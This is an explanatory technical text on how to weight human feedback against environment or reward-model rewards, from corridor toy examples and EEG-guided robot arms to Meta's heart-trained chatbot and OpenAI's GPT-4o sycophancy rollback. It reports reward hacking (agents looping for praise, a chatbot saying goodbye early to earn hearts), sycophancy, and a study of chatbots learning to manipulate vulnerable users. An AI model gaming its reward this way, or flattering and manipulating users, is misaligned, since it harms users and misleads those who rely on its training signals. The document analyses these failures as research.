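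DQN-TAMER can keep using a person's feedback after they leave because the feedback network still predicts what they would have said. If an episode lasts 100 steps on average, the feedback weight w is still about 0.74 when the labels stop after 30 episodes. The predictions therefore keep guiding the agent for thousands more steps while the Q-network is still learning. This helps if the predictions are right. If the person taught something wrong, the mistake keeps affecting the agent until w shrinks or the agent's action values grow large enough to outweigh it.

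Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car in a physical maze, using a real person's facial expressions as feedback. A neural network sorted camera images of the person's face into eight categories. "Happy" counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. Classification errors flipped the label for about 15% of the expressions, which corresponds to C = 0.85 if the person's own reactions were always right. The car still learned to navigate the maze. The researchers report no learning times for it and no comparison with a car trained without feedback, so the demonstration shows that the method can tolerate such errors but not how much the feedback helped.

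## How the feedback weight changes what is learned

A feedback weight of w = 0.1 can make human feedback dominant or negligible, depending on how large the feedback and the environment reward are and how often each arrives. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a task of 1,000 steps, and a person marks every step with a +1. The weighted feedback adds up to 100 points, ten times the reward for finishing. If the person marks only ten steps, it adds up to 1 point. If a designer divides every environment reward by 100, the feedback counts for 100 times as much relative to the reward, although w hasn't changed.

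### When looping pays more than finishing

In the corridor, the weight can change which behaviour earns the most. The agent is in square 4, one step from a goal worth +1, and learns from R + wH, the environment reward plus the weighted human feedback. It can step right and finish, or step left to square 3 and back again forever. This loop is a positive reward cycle if the praise outweighs the criticism.

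Suppose the person responds to a step right with probability Lₚ, usually with praise, and to a step left with probability Lₙ, usually with criticism. As before, errors shrink the average label by the factor 2C − 1. Finishing at once is then worth, on average,

$$1 + w(2C-1)L_p$$

and looping for ever is worth

$$w(2C-1)\,\frac{\gamma L_p - L_n}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the gain from one lap, with criticism now and praise one step later. Dividing by 1 − γ² adds up all the laps, since each takes two steps. Looping therefore wins when

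$$w(2C-1)\left[\frac{\gamma L_p - L_n}{1-\gamma^2} - L_p\right] > 1$$

Take γ = 0.99, C = 0.8, Lₚ = 0.5 and Lₙ = 0.3, which describes a fairly accurate trainer who praises more readily than they criticise. Looping is worth about 5.88w and finishing is worth 1 + 0.3w, so looping wins once w is above 0.18. At w = 0.2, one "good" is worth only a fifth of the goal, but the agent still earns more by never reaching it. The threshold moves a long way when one of the assumptions changes:

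| Change to the example | Looping wins when w is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18 |
| The trainer never criticises (Lₙ = 0) | 0.07 |
| The trainer criticises more often (Lₙ = 0.4) | 0.39 |
| Praise and criticism are equally frequent (Lₙ = 0.5) | Looping never wins |
| Every label is correct (C = 1) | 0.11 |
| The agent looks less far ahead (γ = 0.9) | 5.8 |
| The goal is worth 10 | 1.8 |
| Every step costs 0.01 | 0.36 |

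The imbalance between praise and criticism causes the looping here, and labeling errors weaken both, so more accurate labels make looping more attractive. A penalty of 0.01 per step doubles the threshold, because the total penalty for an endless loop is 1.

Responding to good and bad actions at equal rates protects the agent from reward loops only on average. The simulated trainer in the experiments by Griffith and colleagues did this, yet reward shaping still trapped the agent in loops when labels were rare or unreliable. The loops probably arose because their version stores the feedback for each action and adds it to the reward whenever the agent repeats that action. If the trainer has praised the step right from square 3 but hasn't yet labelled the step left from square 4, the agent gains extra reward every time it goes back and forth. A trainer who responds to one action in ten will take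 about ten laps to label the step left as bad.

Action biasing avoids this accumulation, but its weight has to be small compared with the gap between action values. With γ = 0.99, an agent with perfect estimates values a step right from square 3 at 0.99 and a step left at 0.97. If the trainer mislabels that square six times in ten, as in the earlier example, the average labels favour "left" by 0.4, and any weight above 0.05 makes the agent turn back. The environment reward opposes this mistake only weakly, because a step the wrong way delays the goal's reward of 1 by just two steps.

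### Brain signals and a robot arm

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, compared several weights in a more difficult task. A simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach an object on a cluttered table and carry it to a goal. The environment gave a reward only for success and a penalty for collisions. The feedback came from EEG recordings. A classifier checked these for the wave that appears when someone sees a mistake, and gave a mistake probability p. At each of the 250,000 training steps, the arm received a feedback reward of 0.5 − p, multiplied by the weight.

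| Feedback weight | Success rate (± standard deviation) | Average collisions (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The arm's success rate rose from 22% without feedback to 37% at a feedback weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5, where the arm also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that a large weight amplifies errors in the decoded signal and makes the arm overly cautious.

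The standard deviations are almost as large as they can be for a number between 0 and 1 with these averages, so the arm must have succeeded nearly always in some evaluations and hardly ever in others. Kim and colleagues don't say how many runs each row summarises. If the runs were independent, it would take about 62 runs per weight for the gap between 22% and 37% to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for statistical significance. It would take about 23 for the gap between 37% and 14%. The table therefore gives some support for the claim that 0.5 is worse than 0.3, but it can't show that 0.3 is better than 0.1 or 0.2.

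The explanation about caution has much weaker support. With deviations this large, it would take roughly 2,800 runs per weight for the difference in collisions between no feedback and a weight of 0.5 to reach two standard errors. The average number of collisions also goes up and down as the weight increases. An arm that rarely gets close to the object may have fewer collisions simply because it attempts less.

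Kim and colleagues then tested the weight of 0.3 with twelve classifiers, one for each person in the dataset, and ran each five times. Nearly all of these agents learned faster than the one without feedback, which is better evidence that the feedback helped. But the twelve people had watched another robot, and the software replayed their recordings while the simulated arm learned. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched the recordings to the arm's actions. If the software simply played them in order, the feedback was unrelated to those actions, and the improvement must have another cause.

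The best weight was also different in an earlier study by the same group. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on a similar task, and 0.7 gave both the fastest learning and the best final result. In that study, an arm trained on environment reward alone succeeded in about 0% of its attempts even late in training. Because the arm learned almost nothing from the environment reward, there was little useful signal for a large feedback weight to obscure.

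The earlier study also used a different feedback formula, 1 − p, which is never negative and gives 0.5 more per step than 0.5 − p. At a weight of 0.7, this adds 0.35 per step, or 350 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If all episodes have the same length, as they seem to have had, the extra doesn't affect which policy is best. If success ends the episode, the extra rewards the arm for continuing without succeeding. The same weight can therefore be harmless in one program and harmful in another because of a constant in the feedback formula.

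### Label size and task size

Griffith and colleagues tested how many points a label should be worth when the trainer is less reliable. They used action biasing in their small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where winning earned 500 points, and set the value of each label to 0, 500 or 1,000 points. In Pac-Man, with labels on half of all actions and C = 0.8, the agent learned faster with a value of 1,000 than without feedback. With labels on every action but C = 0.55, it learned far more slowly with a value of 1,000 than without feedback, and a value of 0 worked best.

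Larger labels increase the noise as well as the information. If the correct label is +1,000 and 20% of labels are wrong, the labels the agent receives average +600 with a standard deviation of 800. If 45% are wrong, they average +100 with a standard deviation of 995. Each wrong label also pushes the agent away from the correct action with a signal worth twice as much as a win.

The label value didn't need to be exact when the trainer was reasonably good. At C = 0.8, label values of 100, 500 and 1,000 could all produce good results in both games. This suggests that a designer needs only a rough estimate of the trainer's reliability, unless the labels are close to random.

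In a second test, Griffith and colleagues kept all the settings but expanded Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars, which produced 33,360 states. To build a simulated trainer for this many states, they ran the learning algorithm 500 times for 50,000 episodes each and treated the highest-valued action in each state as correct. The trainer labelled half of the actions, with C = 0.8. The learning curves for action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping now looked like those of an agent without feedback, while Advise still learned faster.

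The way the feedback's influence decayed explains this well. In all three failing techniques, a label raised the influence of feedback on that action in that state by 1, and the influence then fell by 0.001 per step. A single label therefore had no influence left after 1,000 steps. The small Frogger has only about 256 states, so the agent often returns to the same one within that time. In the larger version it usually doesn't, so most labels lose their influence before they can affect what the agent does.

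Griffith and colleagues didn't retune the three techniques for the larger grid, and they expected that giving feedback more influence and reducing it more slowly would restore the benefit. The test shows that good settings don't carry over to a larger task, but the techniques could still work there with new ones. Advise needed no new settings because its one parameter, the estimate of C, describes the trainer rather than the task. DQN-TAMER's weight fades by a fixed fraction at every step, so, like the older schedules, it has to be set for the size of the task.

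### Putting several rewards on one scale

Recent work on language models has tried to make weights easier to interpret by rescaling each reward. Developers often train a model on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. A program usually computes both rewards, but the weighting problem is the same as with human labels.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and one of them earns nothing. The rescaled scores are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other answer earns one of two possible rewards or both.

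An alternative method, GDPO, rescales each reward separately, then multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. An answer that earns both rewards now scores +1.41, and one that earns a single reward scores +0.71, before a final rescaling across all the questions. Rescaling each reward separately also removes the effect of its units, so a weight of 0.5 means practically the same thing whether a short answer earns 1 point or 100.

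Reducing the weight on a reward had less effect than one would expect in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained the model DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then reduced the weight on the length reward. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the proportion of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learns it first under almost any weight.

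Human approval can be the easier reward too, since a robot may earn praise for moving smoothly long before it can lift anything. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the easy reward for a short answer only if the answer was also correct. Under GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%. It also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. Lowering the easy reward's weight then steadily relaxed the length limit. A similar rule in the corridor would count praise only if the agent eventually enters the goal. That would stop the agent from looping for ever, though it might still loop a few times before entering.

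Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of frequency either. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, point out that a reward can teach the model something only when the answers in a group differ on it. If each answer earns a two-valued reward with probability p, a group of G answers contains a difference with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of four contains both successes and failures 88% of the time when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, and 4% of the time when p is 0.01. The reward with the higher p therefore influences training in about 22 times as many groups, even if both rewards have the same weight. To reduce this imbalance, Zheng and colleagues multiply the rarer signal by the square root of the ratio, here about 4.7, up to a chosen maximum. In a test where models learned to call software tools, this correction brought the reward for correct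 formatting to 0.8 in 14 to 15 training steps, compared with 19 under GDPO. The final results were similar, so the correction mainly affected speed.

Such a correction is riskier with human labels because it also amplifies mistakes. Rescaling alone already does this to some extent. If 16 answers receive 15 "good" labels and one "bad", the answer labelled "bad" gets a rescaled score of −3.75, compared with about ±0.97 for every answer when the labels are evenly split. If that "bad" label is a mistake, it has almost four times the effect it would have in an evenly split group. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that uneven or two-valued rewards can concentrate most of the learning signal on one answer.

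A further complication is that the signals overlap. A trainer who approves of whatever scores points adds little new information, and their feedback mostly increases the weight of the environment reward. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to correct for this by removing the correlation between rewards before applying the weights. But when two rewards with weights a and b overlap too much, the correction gives the lighter one a negative weight. For positive weights this happens when their correlation exceeds

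$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics test where the two rewards were nearly identical, the model learned to avoid the lower-weighted one, which was for correct formatting. The average formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The same could happen with a human trainer. Suppose the environment reward takes two values equally often, and the trainer tries to give a matching label but is wrong 20% of the time. The correlation is then 0.6, which is above the limit, so the correction would train the agent to earn fewer "good" labels for a given environment reward. Removing overlap is therefore dangerous when the trainer and the environment mostly agree.

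### Fixed, fading and constrained weights

A fixed weight is the simplest choice, but finding one that works usually takes several attempts. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a weight "has no meaning on its own", because it depends on the units of the quantities it balances and rarely transfers to another problem. In their example, finding a weight that set half of a neural network's parameters to zero took seven complete training runs. With a live trainer, each attempt could also require new labels, because the trainer would be judging a different agent.

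Some compromises between environment reward and approval are also never the best policy under any fixed weight. Suppose a robot has three possible policies. The first earns 10 in environment reward and 0 in approval, the second earns 4 of each, and the third earns 0 in environment reward and 10 in approval. With feedback weight w, they are worth 10, 4 + 4w and 10w. The second policy beats the first only if w is above 1.5 and beats the third only if w is below 0.67, so no weight makes it the best.

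The designer can select the compromise directly with a constraint, by asking for the highest environment reward among policies whose approval is at least 4 in every run. If the requirement applies only to the average over many runs, the robot could use the first policy in 60% of runs and the last one in 40%. This would meet the requirement and earn an average environment reward of 6, but the robot would ignore the person completely in most runs.

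In practice, an algorithm can enforce an average requirement by adjusting the weight during training, a technique called the Lagrangian method. If h is the required average label and H̄ is the recent average, the update is

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w + \eta\,[\,h - \bar H\,]\big)$$

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while approval is too low and falls once it is high enough. The designer no longer has to guess w but does have to choose h, which is easier to explain to other people and to check afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that aren't negotiable, and accept ordinary weights for preferences.

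Noisy labels make it harder to choose h, the minimum average label the algorithm requires. If the trainer is right 80% of the time and labels every action, even a perfect agent gets an average label of only +0.6. An algorithm that requires +0.8 will raise the weight on feedback without limit and may end up ignoring the environment reward. The same happens if the trainer leaves and the algorithm counts silence as 0. A constraint on human feedback therefore needs estimates of how often the trainer is right (C) and how often the trainer gives a label (L), and a rule for what to do when the labels stop.

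It's also possible to put the constraint on the environment reward. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, train two policies side by side. One learns only from a helper reward, which a person has written to guide the agent. The other learns from both rewards, and must do at least as well on the task as the first. Its reward at each step is

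$$(1+\lambda)\,R + H$$

where H is the helper reward and λ, which is never negative, rises whenever the combined policy falls behind. This amounts to a feedback weight of 1/(1 + λ), so the helper's share starts to shrink as soon as it does more harm in the mixture than it would alone. Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and found that it worked well even with helper rewards written by people who weren't experts. They didn't test it with yes-or-no labels, but a model that predicts such labels could supply H.

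Fading reduces the feedback weight over training, so that feedback is only a temporary aid. Good evidence supports this approach when the environment reward is correct but learning from it is slow. Knox and Stone's most successful techniques used fading weights. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, with a stronger model as the teacher. A constant weight on the teacher's guidance worked at first, but progress soon levelled off. A starting weight ten times as large held back the reward early in training. The best schedule reduced the weight to zero at step 200 and used only the task reward after that. It outperformed a schedule that reached zero only at the end of training.

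The feedback weight has to keep falling even when the agent gets stuck. Suppose the weight in the corridor starts at 1 and falls by 2% after each episode, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. It would take 85 episodes to fall below the loop threshold of 0.18. But an agent that has learned to loop never finishes an episode, so the weight never falls. Limiting the length of each episode solves this, as does reducing the weight after every step.

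Changing the weight also changes the task the agent is learning. Its action values reflect the old weight for a while, and so do any stored rewards, unless the program stores R and H separately. It is unknown how fast the weight can change before learning becomes unstable, and Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of weight changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

### When fading is a mistake

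A person sometimes objects to behaviour because the environment reward leaves something out, and the agent then needs the feedback permanently. Kim, Shin and Lee note that people like a robot arm to keep its distance from obstacles, even if this makes its path longer. Suppose an arm can reach a goal worth +1 in 10 steps by passing close to a glass, or in 12 steps by going around it. With γ = 0.99, the short path's discounted return is about 0.02 higher. If the person reliably criticises one step of the short path, any weight above roughly 0.02 keeps the arm on the longer one. A weight that starts at 1 and fades by 2% per episode falls below 0.02 after about 194 episodes. From then on, the arm earns more by passing close to the glass.

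The same problem affects algorithms that reduce the influence of feedback automatically. *M3HF* (2025) describes a system that turns people's comments into new reward functions for several cooperating agents. The system lowers the weights of older reward functions and adjusts the weight of the newest according to whether performance on the original reward improved. This filters out bad advice if the original reward is right. In the boat race, a comment such as "finish the race" would lower the score from targets, so the system would treat it as bad advice. Advise would also eventually override the spectator's feedback, because the agent would become more certain with experience that hitting targets earns the most.

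Lee and colleagues' constraint would not suppress the spectator's feedback in this way, but it would not resolve the conflict either. A boat trained on approval alone would finish the race but hit few targets. The combined policy could easily match that low score, so λ would fall to 0, leaving an ordinary sum of the two rewards with a feedback weight of 1. Whether the boat finished would again depend on the size of each reward.

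Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, make the correction permanent. They start from a reward that a person has written and add a learned term g:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

One example is a traffic system that earns reward for a high average speed. It can raise this average by having vehicles block the on-ramps, so other cars never get onto the motorway. To find such problems, the algorithm shows a person two runs, one from the agent trained on the current reward and one from a safe reference policy, and asks which is better. Where the person agrees with the written reward, training keeps the correction g close to zero. Where the person disagrees, training mostly lowers the reward for the run they disliked rather than raising the reward for the other.

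This method uses comparisons between whole runs, which take longer to judge than single actions, but it needs relatively few because most of the written reward stays as it is. In tests on tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A program judged the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with people who are consistently mistaken.

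When feedback and environment reward disagree, the labels alone aren't enough to tell which is wrong. A trainer who thinks the goal is at the left end of the corridor and a spectator who wants the boat to finish both object to behaviour that earns a high reward. Fading out the feedback corrects the trainer's mistake, but it is the wrong response to the spectator's objection. Asking people why they objected can help separate these cases, but no weighting rule includes that step. If the label was a hint about how to reach the goal, its influence can fade once the agent has learned the way. If it concerned something the reward omits, a designer can add that to the reward, learn a lasting correction, or set a minimum level of approval.

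## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Developers can treat a chatbot as a reinforcement learning agent whose state is the conversation so far and whose action is the next reply. A heart or thumbs-up under the reply is the human feedback. A chatbot has no game score to weigh against this feedback, so developers instead use reward models, usually one for helpfulness and one for safety, which are trained to predict paid annotators' judgements. The feedback weight sets how much users' reactions count relative to those judgements.

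Most of the trainers described so far knew they were teaching an agent. Chatbots have millions of users, who usually talk to them for other reasons and rarely react to their replies.

### Who reacts

*WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, for feedback in the user's next message. About 82% of these messages contained no feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% that contained praise. Users click feedback buttons even less often. On Meta's chatbot, they put a heart on about one message in a thousand.

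The few labels that arrive can give a badly wrong impression of the whole. Suppose a proportion q of replies satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs-up with probability L₊, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down with probability L₋. The share of thumbs-up among all clicks is

$$\frac{q\,L_+}{q\,L_+ + (1-q)\,L_-}$$

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive but the estimated true quality was 83%. These figures come from an earlier filing about the paper's method. By the formula above, this gap would appear if dissatisfied users clicked about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones.

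Collecting more clicks doesn't solve the problem, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts depend on three unknowns, the share of good replies and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click. If 1,000 replies bring 3 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, perhaps 80% of the replies were good and dissatisfied users clicked eight times as often as satisfied ones, or perhaps half were good and dissatisfied users clicked twice as often. Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic, estimate quality and response rates for each group, and weight each group by its share of all conversations. They tested this on a public dataset with simulated clicks, using scores from the language model GPT-4 as the truth. Their best version came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while the plain average was off by 25 to 43. But it needed a rough idea of the response rates in advance,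 and versions without one were off by 22 to 33 points.

A reward model has to rank replies, so errors in the feedback would do little harm if they affected all replies equally. They do more harm when some kinds of reply attract clicks for reasons other than quality. *WildReward* gives the example of a chatbot that gets negative feedback for correctly refusing a sensitive request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most user complaints follow an unsatisfying answer, so they do carry information. Training on this feedback raised scores on MTBench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark.

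### Meta's heart classifier

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions. They first compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who like the product probably both react more and stay longer. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they had the strongest link to staying and an unambiguous meaning.

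They then trained a classifier, P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Its training set held a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. The researchers oversampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the set. They labeled every other reply 0, treating a missing heart as a "no". Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions also correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, as measured in live tests.

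In the last step, they trained three copies of a chatbot based on the language model Llama 3 70B. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made that reply more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Every copy used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so these weights seem to divide the training among the reward models rather than combine scores for a single reply, as a weight like w in the sum R + wH would.

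Meta randomly assigned users to the three copies and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
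| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, much more so than the 28% gain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 19%, calculated as if every prompt were independent. The true interval is probably wider, because one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, as Cobot's User M did.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret. The helpfulness model learned from comparisons between replies, so only differences between its scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would change no comparison but would shrink the 16% to about 2%. Measured by score differences, the loss is real but modest. The aggressive copy scores 0.25 below the baseline, and for two replies with that gap, the model predicts that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. For the moderate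 copy's gap of 0.07, the figure is 52%.

Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. The classifier was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

### Why the classifier rewarded goodbyes

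Users often give a heart as a closing gesture. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The probability of a heart combines two things, whether the user likes the reply and whether this is a moment when they would react:

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{user likes it}) \times P(\text{user reacts} \mid \text{user likes it})$$

A farewell can raise the second factor without raising the first. The classifier learns only from whether a heart arrived, so it can't separate the two factors, and it scores a friendly goodbye highly even when the user has just said hello. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. When users typed gibberish, the aggressive copy sometimes said goodbye in every turn. Both copies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

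The chatbot learned to end conversations early because users tend to give praise at the end. The corridor agent that passes the loop threshold does the opposite and never finishes, because each step earns praise.

The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. If replies with "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Even that estimate is probably too high, because a user who wanted to keep talking has little reason to reward a farewell. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or closing phrases without the word "bye". The rate also measures hearts per prompt, so it would rise if conversations got shorter and users still gave one heart at the end, even if they were no happier.

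Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the aggressive copy and considered the moderate one a good balance. But the moderate copy showed about 60% of the aggressive copy's increase in goodbyes and only 35% of its increase in hearts. Goodbyes seem easy to learn, like the short answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so lowering the weight may not prevent them.

Han and colleagues suggest fixing this by counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell would then earn credit when the user is leaving but not when the user has just arrived. They didn't test this, and it depends on the helpfulness model giving the farewell a lower score in the second case.

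Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the classifier scored some valid refusals poorly. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to correct the problem. In the offline tests, safety violations rose by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

### Thumbs-up as one vote in a ranking

A second Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on fifteen versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from annotators who compared pairs of replies. They also trained classifiers to predict users' behaviour, including thumbs-up, hearts and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They found four biases in these user signals:

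- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A classifier trained on this data prefers long answers to questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels varies greatly between uses, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict labels well by recognising the use, without learning to judge replies.
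- The classifier gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

Like a trainer's repeated mistakes in one square of the corridor, these biases don't average out. With more data, a classifier would only predict more confidently that users like farewells.

V12 showed how optimising a reward model too hard can fail. Before a release, the team measured how often each of two reward models preferred the new version's replies to the old one's. The model trained on conversations with real users preferred V12's replies in 70.7% of cases, but the one trained on internal conversations preferred them in only 43.7%. In the live test, the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the product) barely changed, at +0.05%, and its depth (how much active users did) fell by 2.9%. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved both. Nie and colleagues now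 treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and keep the preference rate below 65%, ideally near 60%.

The evidence for that limit is a single failure. V12 is also weak evidence against thumbs-up in particular, because the reward models learned mainly from annotators' comparisons. It does show that a learned reward becomes unreliable when training moves the chatbot far from the replies the reward model learned from, and Nie and colleagues judged the user signals even more vulnerable.

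They therefore kept two user signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, but only for ranking samples. A model writes several replies to a real prompt, and the highest-scoring reply enters the training data if its score is above a threshold. The two signals may partly offset each other, since thumbs-up favours replies that end the conversation.

Ranking limits how far a bias can spread in one round. If 0.72% of replies contain "bye" and the ranking always puts them first, choosing the best of four raises their share to 2.8%. Training the model to match those choices and repeating the process raises it to 11%. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four replies, but over roughly 10,000 training steps. Nie and colleagues rebuild their ranked dataset once per version, and annotators' preferences still guide the ranking. So ranking and direct optimisation differ partly in how often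 they use the same signal to select replies.

Some habits spread even when the reward doesn't favor them. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns. This may also be why Han's aggressive copy kept saying goodbye after it had said it once.

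### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward for a much larger product, ChatGPT. On April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

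Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

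Testing each change separately can easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the difference by 0.08 in favour of the flattering reply. With any one change, the frank reply still scores higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher, so training makes it more likely, even though the weight on the primary reward hasn't changed.

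Neither of OpenAI's statements gives the weights of the reward signals or reports results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from those ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the other changes included fresher data and memory of past conversations.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of users' reactions. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the *New York Times*, adds that OpenAI chose this version because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the model's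 behaviour had warned against it.

Users may prefer a reply that harms them. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes experiments by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. A thumbs-up from such a user would accurately reflect their approval, so none of the corrections for noisy labels would remove it.

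An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. In experiments with simulated users, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that a chatbot could learn to manipulate the 2% who were vulnerable while behaving well with everyone else (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

### Training directly on good and bad labels

Meta's method needs a classifier between the labels and the chatbot, but a developer can also train the chatbot directly on the labels. This used to be difficult because standard methods expected pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Users normally see and judge only one reply, so their labels are *unpaired*.

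Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, solved this with a method named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO compares the chatbot in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting version, π₀. For a reply y to a prompt x, it calculates

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The reference point z estimates how far the chatbot has moved from its starting version overall. The loss for each label is then

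$$\text{good: } \lambda_D\,[\,1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))\,], \qquad \text{bad: } \lambda_U\,[\,1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))\,]$$

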